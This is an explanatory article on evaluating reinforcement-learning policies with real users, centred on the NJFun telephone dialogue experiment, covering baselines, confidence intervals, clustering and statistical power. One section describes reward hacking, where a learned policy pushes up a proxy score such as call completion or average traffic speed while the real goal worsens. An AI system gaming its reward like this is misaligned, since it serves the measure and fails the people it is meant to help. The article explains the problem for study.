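# Optimising a Measured Reward and Testing the Gain on New Users in Reinforcement Learning

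## Rewards, policies and the gap between training and test

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. The program acts, its surroundings respond, and it occasionally receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the program's behaviour to increase the total future reward. Early applications were mostly in games, industrial control and operations research. Since the late 1990s, researchers have also applied the method to systems that deal with people, such as telephone information lines and news sites.

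When a system interacts with people, its reward is usually something a computer can calculate from its logs, such as whether a call ended with the right database query or whether a reader clicked on a headline. An algorithm can raise this score for the people whose behaviour was logged, but that doesn't establish how much of the improvement other people will see or whether it will be worth anything to them. The literature is easy to misread on both points, partly because the meanings of "training" and "test" vary between papers.

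### A telephone system that can ask again

When a caller to a railway enquiry line names a station, the speech recogniser might return "Newark" with a confidence score. The system can then ask "Did you say Newark?" or go straight to the next question. Asking takes time and may irritate the caller, but skipping the question risks giving a timetable for the wrong city. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning of dialogue management* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) calls the direct question an explicit confirmation. It also describes implicit confirmation, which includes the check in the next prompt ("What time would you like to leave for Newark?"). This shortens calls but makes a wrong guess harder to correct.

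The *state* summarises everything in the call so far that affects the next choice: which item the system is trying to obtain, whether it has a value for that item, and whether the recogniser's confidence was low or high. An *action* is something the system can do next, here confirming or moving on. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The *reward* in this example is given only at the end of the call, and is 1 if the caller gets the right timetable and 0 otherwise.

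A Markov decision process, or MDP, combines these pieces with a table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of each possible next state for every state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Real callers may not fit this assumption. Someone whom the system has already misheard twice may answer more curtly than someone on a first attempt, but the MDP gives both callers the same transition probabilities unless the state records the earlier trouble.

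Suppose, with invented numbers, that the station is the only thing the system needs. When confidence is low the recogniser is right 60 per cent of the time, so moving on has an expected reward of 0.60. Asking gives the caller a chance to correct the mistake and raises the figure to 0.80. When confidence is high, moving on is worth 0.95 and asking only 0.93, because a few callers hang up at the needless question. The best policy asks at low confidence and moves on at high. Longer calls complicate this, since each choice affects which choices come later. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, handle the complication with a standard recursion:

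Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. R(s, a) is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 applied to later rewards. The sum is over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions available in each. A computer starts with guesses for Q and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. The policy is then to take the action with the highest Q in each state.

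Singh and colleagues estimate the probabilities by counting how often the system landed in s′ out of all the times it took action a in state s. This requires a log in which the system tried both confirming and moving on in the same states, so they first ran an *exploratory policy*, which picks at random among the actions the designers allow. Copying good behaviour from an existing log would not work because, as Schatzmann and colleagues point out, a log may show which calls succeeded but not which action was best at a given moment, so learning by example could only recover the choices the system made most often.

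### Scores, goals and baselines

The railway presumably wants callers to get what they need without much trouble. Completing the call is a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for that aim. A *goal measure* is a separate measurement closer to the aim, such as a survey question about whether the caller would ring again, and the designers keep it out of training. The *training population* is the people whose calls filled the log, and the *fresh population* is people with no calls in it.

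The *predicted value* of a policy is the average reward its designers expect before they deploy it. In the MDP approach, the calculation that chooses the policy also produces this value, which is the highest Q-value at the start of a call. The *realised value* is the average reward the policy earns with the fresh population, which a test with a limited number of callers can only estimate. The *gain* is the difference in average reward between the learned policy and a *baseline* policy. Readers need to know the baseline to interpret the gain, because a random choice between prompts is usually easier to beat than a policy written by an experienced designer.

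### Two meanings of "train" and "test"

In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, the training and test scores come from the same model. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the generalisation gap as the model's average loss on the test data minus its average loss on the training data. They extend this definition to reinforcement learning by keeping the policy fixed and changing its environment, so the gap is the policy's average reward in the training environments minus its average reward in the test environments. In their healthcare example, each patient is an environment, so treating new patients means generalising to new environments. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the term to compare a single policy's average rewards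 in training and test environments.

Studies with human users often use "training" and "test" differently from supervised learning. "Training" is the period in which an exploratory policy collects data, and "test" is the period in which the learned policy meets new users. Researchers hope the reward will rise from training to test. In the NJFun telephone experiment, the average reward on a scale from −1 to 1 rose from 0.048 in training to 0.274 in test, while the value predicted from the MDP for the learned policy was 0.534. The difference between the first two figures is not a generalisation gap, because the learned policy never spoke to the training callers and so has no training score in the supervised sense.

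News recommendation has its own version of the split. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) describes how Yahoo's front page divided its traffic. In a small "learning bucket", algorithms experimented with articles to estimate their click rates. In the "deployment bucket", usually the larger of the two, the site showed each visitor the article with the best current estimate. Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues (2010), in *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees*, report click rates for three algorithms in both buckets, as multiples of the rate that random choice earns:

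| Algorithm | Learning bucket | Deployment bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Exp4.P | 1.0525 | 1.6512 |
| Exp4 | 1.0988 | 1.5309 |
| ε-greedy | 1.3827 | 1.4290 |

The three algorithms rank in opposite orders in the two columns, so anyone who judged the finished policies by the learning column would have picked the worst one. The ε-greedy algorithm spent most of its visits on whichever article already looked best, which earned clicks at the time but taught it less. Exp4.P gave up clicks to explore and ended with the better policy. Beygelzimer and colleagues estimated all six figures from more than 41 million logged visits and did not run the algorithms live, but the two columns would measure different things either way.

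### Splitting the shortfall

The number to hold a test average against is therefore the predicted value. Let P be the predicted value and T the average reward in the test, and put two unmeasured quantities between them. A is what the learned policy would earn on average if the training population called it over and over. B is the realised value, the average over the whole fresh population, from which the test callers are a sample. Then:

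P − T = (P − A) + (A − B) + (B − T)

This holds whatever the numbers are, because A and B cancel. P − A is the estimation error on the training population, the people who supplied the logs. The log may hold too few calls in some states, or the state may leave out something that matters. Another source of error is the winner's curse, the tendency to overestimate whichever option looks best when estimates are noisy. A − B is the change caused by different users. B − T is sampling error in the test, which may happen to draw easy or difficult callers.

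The user term, A − B, is Kirk and colleagues' generalisation gap with callers in place of environments. It can be nonzero even when both groups of callers come from the same pool. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping* notes that a policy tuned on a limited number of training environments typically overfits them, even when the test environments come from the same distribution. In a simulator, a researcher can measure A directly by running the learned policy in its training environments again. With people, the researcher would have to bring back everyone who took part in training, and they would already know the system.

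Some invented numbers for the railway line show how the sum works. The MDP predicts that the learned policy will complete 80 per cent of calls. In the test 200 new callers ring once each, and 70 per cent succeed. Suppose an all-knowing observer could add that the policy would complete 72 per cent of calls with the training population and 67 per cent with the fresh population. In percentage points:

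80 − 70 = (80 − 72) + (72 − 67) + (67 − 70) = 8 + 5 − 3

The −3 means that the test callers happened to be slightly easier than the population they came from, which made the shortfall look smaller than it was. A chance difference of that size is unremarkable, since the standard error is about 3.3 points for 200 independent calls with a true rate of 67 per cent.

The published results would include only the 80 and the 70. A much better model (79 per cent for the training population) and a much harder fresh population (70 per cent) would give the same two numbers, but split the ten-point gap into 1 + 9 + 0. If estimation error dominates, the designers need more logged calls or a better description of the state, whereas if the users differ, they need training callers who resemble the later ones.

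The gain over the exploratory policy should also be measured on new callers. If the exploratory policy completed 55 per cent of the training calls, the 15-point rise from 55 to 70 mixes a change of policy with a change of callers. If that policy would have completed only 48 per cent of calls from the fresh population, the true gain there is 67 − 48, or 19 points. If the fresh callers were easier to serve, the same 15-point rise might include no gain from the new policy. Randomly assigning new callers to the two policies removes differences between the groups from the comparison, except for sampling error. A small shortfall does not by itself show that a policy is good, because a policy acting at random is likely to have a generalisation gap of zero, as Kirk and colleagues remark.

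Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) used a closely related decomposition for image classifiers in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They built new test sets for two standard benchmarks, trying to follow the original recipes closely, and accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They split each drop into an "adaptivity gap" (the effect of tuning models against the old test images), a "distribution gap" (systematic differences in the new images) and sampling error. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends at most about one point either side, so sampling error could not explain the fall. One model's results could not distinguish the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, so they compared many models. If tuning had inflated the old scores, later models should have lost the most, because more tuning had gone into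 them. They lost less, and each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed most of the drop to differences in the new images.

Every classifier's score fell in that experiment, but the differences between classifiers remained and even grew. A predicted value can be far off even when the predicted gain is real. Unfortunately, trials with human users can rarely compare dozens of models this way, because they can often test only one learned policy.

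### Whether the score tracks the goal

P, A, B and T are all averages of the proxy reward. Suppose that all three error terms were zero for the railway line, and the learned policy completed exactly the 80 per cent of calls that the MDP predicted. It might do so by double-checking every station, date and time. Callers who sit through the questions reach the right timetable and the log records a success, but fewer of them ring again. The sum leaves out the survey answers, so none of its terms measures this loss.

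Designers usually have a reason for the proxy they choose. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises that reason as a correlation between the proxy and the true reward across the states and actions that an existing base policy visits. One of its cases is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars help to regulate the flow among human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes there, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary driving. When an algorithm optimised average speed, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below what the base policy had achieved.

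For the railway's phone line, a designer might check the training log and find that callers were satisfied in most completed calls. But the log covers only calls made under the exploratory policy. The learned policy steers callers into a different mix of situations, where completion may no longer indicate satisfaction. This would be a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

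*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) sets a stricter standard. It calls a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Laidlaw and colleagues object that only rescaled copies of the true reward would meet this standard, which rules out nearly every proxy in use. Judging a finished trial requires a narrower test than either definition, which is whether the learned policy moved the goal measure in the same direction as the score, relative to the baseline.

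Answering this question requires data that the reward log does not contain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the mismatch as proxy reward minus true reward for each state and action, and averages its absolute value over the situations a policy visits. But the paper also notes that nobody has direct access to the true reward in practical settings. The railway could partly answer the question by asking callers under both policies the same survey question and comparing their answers with the completion rates.

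## The NJFun experiment with human callers

NJFun was an experimental telephone service that told callers about things to do in New Jersey. A team at AT&T Labs built it and described it in papers published between 2000 and 2002. In *Automatic Optimization of Dialogue Management*, Litman, Kearns and colleagues write that earlier researchers had proposed reinforcement learning for dialogue without building a system, trained on simulated callers, or searched very few policies (18 in one case). The AT&T team had NJFun make dialogue choices at random for one group of people, used the logs to learn which choices led to completed calls, and then tested the resulting policy on a second group.

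### What NJFun had to decide

NJFun needed to know the type of activity a caller wanted, the town and the time of day, which the papers call attributes. There were nine activity types, such as wineries, museums and zoos, and the time could be morning, afternoon or evening. NJFun asked for the attributes in that order, each at most twice, then searched its database and read out the matches. *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System* (Singh, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) reports that the database had 149 entries. If NJFun had failed to obtain an attribute, it searched with a wildcard, so a caller who wanted wineries but whose town it had not obtained would hear about wineries all over the state.

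The designers fixed the decisions they considered obvious, for instance that NJFun should not say goodbye at the start of a call. They left open how much initiative to give the caller and whether to confirm what the speech recogniser returned.

Initiative depended on the wording of the prompt and on the recogniser's grammar, which is the set of phrases it can recognise at that moment. "How may I help you?" with a broad grammar is *user initiative*, because the caller may give all three attributes at once. A direct request for a town, with a grammar that covers only towns, is *system initiative*. *Mixed initiative* combines a direct request with the broad grammar, in case the caller adds something. Each state offered at most two of these styles, and NJFun always used system initiative for the time of day because there was nothing left to ask after it. For confirmation, NJFun could check a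 value explicitly ("Did you say you are interested in Lambertville?") or move on. It did not include implicit confirmation.

Experts disagreed about both choices. Schatzmann and colleagues describe the trade-off for initiative. An open question lets an experienced caller skip a string of prompts, but it may annoy people who can't tell what the system will understand. Direct questions keep answers short and predictable, so on a noisy line they often help more callers reach their goal.

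### 62 states and 4.4 trillion policies

The state that the learning algorithm used had seven features:

- whether NJFun had greeted the caller;
- which attribute it was working on;
- the recogniser's confidence in the value (low, medium or high), or the caller's yes or no if NJFun had asked for confirmation;
- whether it had a value at all;
- how many times it had asked;
- which grammar it had used last;
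- whether there had been trouble with an earlier attribute.

These features have 960 possible combinations of values, but only 62 of these states can occur in a call. The designers fixed the action in 20 of the 62 and allowed two actions in each of the other 42, which gives 2^42 possible policies, or about 4.4 trillion. Researchers usually compared policies by building a system for each one and recruiting callers for it, which limits a study to a handful of policies.

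The Markov assumption makes it possible to learn about so many policies from a few hundred calls. If the value of confirming a town depends only on the current state, every call that reaches that state and confirms the town adds to the same estimate, whatever NJFun did earlier in the call. The algorithm therefore evaluates 84 combinations of state and action (42 states with 2 actions each).

The drawback, as with the railway line, is that the model treats calls alike when they differ in something the state leaves out. Singh and colleagues accept that such omissions make their model at best an approximation. They deliberately kept the state small because more features would have left fewer calls for each estimate.

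### Callers, tasks and the reward

The callers were 75 AT&T employees not involved in the project, 54 for training and 21 for testing. The team balanced the two groups for gender, English as a first language and experience with spoken dialogue systems. Each person had six tasks in a set order. A web page described the task, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. The person then called NJFun from an office phone and filled in a short web survey. A few people skipped tasks, so the training group made 311 of a possible 324 calls and the test group made 124 of 126.

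The reward was a measure called Binary Completion. A call scored +1 if NJFun searched the database with exactly the three values in the task description, and −1 otherwise, whether a value was missing or wrong.

A program could compute this score only because the team had assigned the tasks, so the right answer was known before each call. The log records what the recogniser returned and what NJFun searched for, but not what the caller wanted. If someone asks for Morristown and the recogniser returns "Lambertville" with high confidence, an unconfirmed search for Lambertville looks the same in the log as a correct one. To score calls from members of the public with their own plans, someone would have to ask them what they had wanted or listen to the recordings, so a public version of NJFun could not have kept training on Binary Completion as it stood.

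Other rewards were possible. Frampton and Lemon (2009), in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, describe earlier work by members of the same team on a train-timetable system called TOOT, where the reward was the caller's answer to a survey question about using the system again (+1 for yes, 0 for maybe, −1 for no). This reward does not require an assigned task, but it does require callers to answer surveys. The choice of reward was a matter of judgement, and Litman, Singh and colleagues write in *NJFun* that one of the method's main limitations is the lack of guidance on which reward to use or how to represent the state.

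### One call from start to finish

In one call for the Lambertville task, the caller first asked for wine tasting in Lambertville in the morning. The recogniser garbled the sentence but picked out all three values. The table shows what NJFun did in the rest of the call.

| State | Action taken | Other action allowed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of call | Open greeting | Direct request for an activity | 0 |
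| Has activity, high confidence | Move on | Confirm activity | 0 |
| Has town, high confidence, no earlier trouble | Confirm town | Move on | 0 |
| Has time, high confidence, no earlier trouble | Confirm time | Move on | 0 |
| Finished with all three attributes | Search and read out the result | None | +1 |

NJFun used a broad grammar to recognise the reply to its open greeting, so it captured the town and time along with the activity before asking about either. It still went through the attributes in order.

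This call alone isn't enough to tell whether its two confirmations were necessary, so NJFun explored randomly during the training calls, picking either action with equal probability. It gave the open greeting 156 times and the direct one 155 times. Callers reached later states by different routes, so those states had fewer visits. Eight of them, all near the end of a call, had fewer than ten.

### From counts to a policy

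Singh and colleagues estimated transition probabilities by counting transitions in the logs, and then ran the Q-value recursion given in the previous section. They set the discount factor γ to 1 after finding that reasonable values of γ made no difference to the policy. With no discounting and no reward until the end, a Q-value is the expected final score, which is the chance of success minus the chance of failure. A Q-value of 0.40 means a 70 per cent chance of completing the task, because 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.

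The calculation passes the final scores backwards through the call. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NJFun confirmed the town 20 times in a certain state, and that 15 callers said yes and 5 said no. If the best available Q-value is 0.6 after a yes and −0.2 after a no, then:

Q(confirm) = 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × (−0.2) = 0.40

If moving on in the same state has an estimated value of 0.30 and confirming has a higher one, the learned policy confirms. Each estimate is based on perhaps 20 calls, so a few different answers could reverse the choice. The estimates are even less reliable in states with fewer than ten visits.

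The learned policy began with the open greeting. If the first attempt at an attribute failed, it used a more directive prompt, with system initiative for the activity and mostly mixed initiative for the town. It tended to confirm values when the recogniser's confidence was low, with a different cut-off for each attribute. These rules are approximate, because the policy also depended on the grammar and on earlier trouble. In the Lambertville call, which Singh and colleagues give as an example of the learned policy, NJFun checked the town and time despite high confidence in both. In some states the two actions had identical Q-values, and NJFun continued to choose between them at random even in the test.

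A designer might have guessed the general pattern, but the team wrote that they would not have predicted how the policy changed its prompting style when it had to ask again.

### What changed between training and test

The test callers did the same six tasks with the learned policy. The results table includes three scores calculated from the logs and five ratings by the callers. A call that went badly shows how the three log scores differ. The task was to find historic sites in Stanhope open in the morning. The caller gave all of this in the first sentence, but NJFun had opened by asking directly for an activity and took only an activity from the reply. It wrongly took this to be "zoo", then corrected it after a confirmation question. It asked twice for the town without success. When the caller said "Stanhope", NJFun had moved on to the time of day, and the recogniser returned nothing. NJFun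 ended up searching all of New Jersey for historic sites open in the morning, and found 11.

The caller rated this call "bad". It scores −1 on Binary Completion because the town was missing. Weak Completion is the number of correct attributes, or −1 if any is wrong, so the call scores 2 out of 3. The third score, named ASR after automatic speech recognition, gives one point for each correct attribute and half a point for each wildcard, so the call scores 2.5.

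The p-value in the last column is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two policies really performed the same.

| Measure | Range | Training | Test | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Completion | −1 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.274 | +0.226 | 0.059 |
| Weak Completion | −1 to 3 | 1.72 | 2.18 | +0.46 | 0.029 |
| ASR | 0 to 3 | 2.48 | 2.67 | +0.19 | 0.038 |
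| Web feedback (good, so-so, bad) | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 0.42 |
| Easy to find the place | 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.39 | +0.01 | 0.98 |
| Knew what to say | 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.64 | −0.07 | 0.71 |
| NJFun understood me | 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.52 | +0.10 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly | 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | −0.15 | 0.55 |

The Binary Completion averages correspond to 163 completed calls out of 311 in training and 79 out of 124 in the test, or 52.4 and 63.7 per cent. The 2002 paper rounds these to 52 and 64. Singh and colleagues' 2000 paper gives the test rate as 63 per cent, but its reward averages are the same, so only the rounding differs. The p-value of 0.059 is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, as the next section discusses.

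The team trained the policy only on Binary Completion, but Weak Completion and ASR also rose. This gives some reassurance that the result doesn't depend on one strict definition of success. The gains aren't independent evidence, though, because all three scores come from the same three values in the same database search. When the team recomputed the policy with Weak Completion as the reward, the new policy made almost the same choices.

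The callers' ratings did not follow the scores. None of the five changed significantly, and three fell slightly. Litman and colleagues added the last four ratings into a single satisfaction score, which went from 13.38 to 13.29 (p = 0.86). The average rating for the question about regular use, the closest thing in the experiment to a goal measure, also fell slightly. With only 21 test callers, the experiment can't rule out a modest rise or fall in satisfaction, but it does show that eleven more completed calls in every hundred did not produce a detectable rise.

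Test callers gave fewer very good and fewer very bad ratings than training callers, to some degree on all five questions. Singh and colleagues had no firm explanation for this. Random prompts might produce both smoother and rougher calls than a fixed policy does, which would spread the ratings out, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

### The choice of baseline

The 11-point gain is over random choice, which the team saw as a possible limitation but accepted for several reasons. They found no agreement, in the literature or among themselves, on the best hand-designed policy, which was likely to depend on the callers, the tasks and the recogniser. They had also written the prompts so that every random sequence made sense to a caller. They then used the training logs to estimate how five standard fixed policies would have done, and the learned policy had the highest estimate.

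In *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users*, Lemon, Georgila and Henderson objected that NJFun's comparison policy acted at random at certain points and was not fully hand-coded. Frampton and Lemon credit NJFun with the first significant evidence that a learned policy can work well with real users, but they criticise the random baseline, the small number of states and the few decisions open to learning. Lemon is an author of both papers, so their criticisms are not independent, but the objection to the baseline is sound. If a competent designer's policy would have completed 62 per cent of the test calls (an invented figure), the gain from learning would be about 2 points, and NJFun's published results would be the same.

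Paek (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, argues that it is unfair to compare a learned policy with a hand-crafted one by average reward, because the designer usually wasn't trying to maximise that reward. He says that if a hand-crafted policy confirms everything below a certain confidence threshold, someone should first tune that threshold to the same reward. This criticism applies to the test by Lemon and colleagues, who set their baseline's confidence threshold by hand. They also describe the baseline's 67.6 per cent completion rate as comparable to the 52 per cent of NJFun's random policy, but their figure is the share of calls that users believed had succeeded, whereas NJFun's is based on an exact match with the task.

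The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing the learned policy with random choice is a fair test of whether the logs contained anything worth learning, and NJFun's result suggests they did. Someone deciding whether to replace a working phone line would want to compare the learned policy with the line's current policy, preferably after a designer has spent some time tuning that policy.

### No control group in the test

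All 21 test callers used the learned policy, so the measured gain combines the effect of the new policy with any effect of the change in callers, as in the railway example. Balancing the groups on three characteristics helps, though the team later found that none of the three had a significant effect on performance. Balancing doesn't control for characteristics the team didn't record. The team could have assigned some of the new callers to the exploratory policy, but fewer would then have used the learned one.

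The instructions also differed. Singh and colleagues told the training callers that they would speak to a different version of NJFun on each call, and that it might even change its behaviour within a call. They mention this notice only for the training group. Neither group knew the purpose of the experiment or which group they were in. Still, people who expect a system to be erratic may speak more carefully or forgive it more in a survey. It's hard to guess which way this would shift the results, but it would probably affect the ratings more than the completion rate.

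Callers in the test group met the same policy on every call and could learn how to talk to it, while callers in the training group met a new mixture of prompts each time. Part of the gain might therefore come from NJFun's consistency, an advantage that almost any fixed policy would have had over random choice. The improvement appeared only in the last four of the six tasks, which fits this explanation but also fits others.

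Lemon and colleagues avoided several of these problems in an experiment with a tourist-information system. Each of their 18 users did five tasks with the learned policy and five with a hand-coded one, and half of them started with the learned policy, so differences between people and the effect of practice largely cancel out. Both policies were also fixed. In the NJFun experiment, a third group of callers using a fixed hand-designed policy during the test period would have provided a stronger baseline and a concurrent comparison. It would also have shown how much of the gain came simply from NJFun behaving the same way on every call.

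## Is the measured gain larger than chance

NJFun's average reward was 0.226 higher in the test than in training, but a different 21 test callers would have produced a larger or smaller gain. A test on new users has to establish how far the measured gain could plausibly be from the gain over the whole population of new users, and whether that gain could be zero.

### An interval for NJFun's gain

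The *standard error* of an estimate is the typical size of its sampling error. Singh and colleagues did not publish one for the gain, but a reader can estimate it from their published p-value of 0.059. People who pool the results of medical trials often make similar calculations, and *Practical methods for incorporating summary time-to-event data into meta-analysis* gives a formula for recovering a variance from a published confidence interval. The figures below are reconstructed from the p-value and do not appear in the NJFun papers.

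In a two-sided test, a p-value of 0.059 means that the estimate is about 1.89 standard errors away from zero. So:

standard error ≈ 0.226 / 1.89 ≈ 0.12

95% interval ≈ 0.226 ± 1.96 × 0.12 ≈ −0.01 to 0.46

The reward runs from −1 to 1, so halving these numbers gives the gain in completion rate. The best estimate is 11 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.5 to 23 points. The reconstruction assumes that the gain averaged over callers, which the team tested, was close to the published gain averaged over calls. The two should be close because almost everyone made all six calls.

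*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) explains that if researchers reran the whole experiment many times and computed such an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true value. It also warns that a non-significant result does not show that there is no effect. In NJFun's case, a true gain of 20 points fits the data about as well as a true gain of 2 points. The experiment makes a large loss implausible but gives little information about the size of the gain.

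In a footnote to their 2002 paper, Singh and colleagues call p-values below 0.05 significant and those below 0.10 a trend. By that rule the gain was a trend, but in their discussion they write that they "verified significant improvements" in the reward. The label matters little, because a p-value of 0.049 would only have moved the lower end of the interval from just below zero to just above it.

The interval may also be slightly too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the usual normal approximation tends to understate uncertainty in language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and NJFun's test group provided only 21 averages. Most of the standard error comes from that small group. If callers varied about as much in both groups, even unlimited training callers would have reduced it only from 0.12 to 0.10.

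Under the same assumption, a rough interval for the learned policy's average of 0.274 is about 0.07 to 0.48. The MDP's prediction of 0.534 lies outside this interval, so an unlucky draw of test callers is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall from the prediction, though chance might still explain the gain.

### Why the caller is the unit of analysis

The p-value of 0.059 comes from comparing 75 people's averages rather than 435 separate calls. Someone whose accent the recogniser handles badly will probably fail on several tasks, so six calls from one person provide less information than one call each from six people. If the team had treated every call as independent, the standard error would have been about 0.10 and the p-value about 0.03. That p-value would have been below the conventional threshold of 0.05, but only because the team would have overstated how much evidence it had.

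Statisticians describe the loss of information with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of calls per person and ρ is the intracluster correlation, which measures how alike one person's calls are. When ρ = 0, a person's calls are no more alike than calls from different people, and the design effect is 1. When ρ = 1, all of a person's calls have the same outcome, so six calls give only as much information as one. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that this simple formula assumes groups of constant size, and NJFun's groups were nearly equal in size.

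Solving the formula for ρ gives ρ = (design effect − 1) / (m − 1). *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* uses this equation to estimate ρ for Australian general practices. For NJFun, the ratio of the two standard errors implies a design effect of about 1.3 and a ρ of roughly 0.07. Because this estimate depends on a small difference between two approximate figures, it supports only the conclusion that ρ is fairly low.

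Tests of language models have the same problem when several questions share a source. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, tripled when he accounted for the grouping. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied maths problems made from templates by changing the names and numbers. Over repeated draws, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. In the second case, 95 per cent intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time.

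A better formula is not always enough when a test has very few groups. Qiu also tried resampling whole templates, a standard remedy, but coverage with ten templates rose only to 85 per cent. With programming tasks from just two code repositories, the equivalent method gave 53 per cent coverage, because two repositories are too few to estimate how much repositories differ. A trial with a handful of callers who each ring forty times would have the same weakness.

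### How many callers would be enough

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a gain of a given size if the gain is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no gain. For two completion rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent calls needed in each group is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 is approximately (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With NJFun's rounded rates of 52 and 64 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.0144, or about 260 calls per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a gain half as large would take about four times as many calls.

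Those are independent calls. If each person makes six and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2 and the requirement doubles to roughly 520 calls per group. The value 0.2 is an assumption, and a cautious one. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most intracluster correlations between 0 and 0.2, and the rough NJFun figure is lower still. Under this assumption, asking people to call more often soon stops helping:

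| Calls per person | Design effect | Calls per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 262 | 262 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 367 | 123 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 524 | 88 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 838 | 70 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 2,826 | 57 |

The requirement would not fall below 53 people per group, however many calls each person made. With ρ at 0.07 and six calls each, about 60 people per group would be enough. NJFun's test group had 21. With a standard error of 6 points, even a true gain of 12 points would have had only about an even chance of producing a p-value below 0.05. The p-value of 0.059 is roughly what a real gain of the reported size would produce in an experiment this small, though chance alone would also produce it occasionally.

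Testing both policies on the same people, as Lemon and colleagues did, can reduce the number of people needed, because the analysis then uses each person's difference between the two policies. Miller similarly recommends comparing two language models question by question. If the models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.) With people, however, practice with one policy may change how they talk to the other. Varying the order helps only if that effect is about the same in both orders.

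### Several measures, subgroups and repeated looks

NJFun's results table has eight measures. If a new policy changed nothing and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625. Holm's procedure starts at the same threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either Holm's or the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to every comparison, not just those a user might prefer to report.

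None of NJFun's eight results is significant after any of these corrections. The smallest p-value, 0.029 for Weak Completion, is well above 0.00625. But the corrections are too strict here, partly because the three log scores nearly duplicate each other. More importantly, the team had trained the policy on Binary Completion, so the main measure was fixed before the test calls began. That one comparison needs no correction, and its p-value stays at 0.059. The two smaller p-values can't replace it just because they are below 0.05.

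Subgroups raise a similar difficulty. After the test, Singh and colleagues divided the calls into "novice" (tasks 1 and 2) and "expert" (tasks 3 to 6). Completion rose from 46 to 69 per cent in expert calls (p < 0.001) and fell from 66 to 55 per cent in novice calls (p < 0.3). They suggested that the policy was slightly optimised for experienced callers, and cited earlier work in which novices caught up with experts after two tasks.

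The earlier work gives the cut some independent support, but the team could have cut the sequence in five places and had also looked for effects of three caller characteristics. A p-value for one chosen cut does not account for these other comparisons. An overall test for whether the policy's effect differed between tasks gave p < 0.01, and this is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the cut. However, a footnote oddly calls policy the within-group factor and task the between-groups factor, although each caller used one kind of system and did all six tasks. This may be a wording mistake, but if the analysis followed the footnote, it did not correctly handle repeated calls from the same person.

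Even a sound p-value would not show that experience caused the gain. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the gain could also have come from the topics of the later calls, which were wineries, theatres and parks. A new trial could state the split in advance and randomise the task order.

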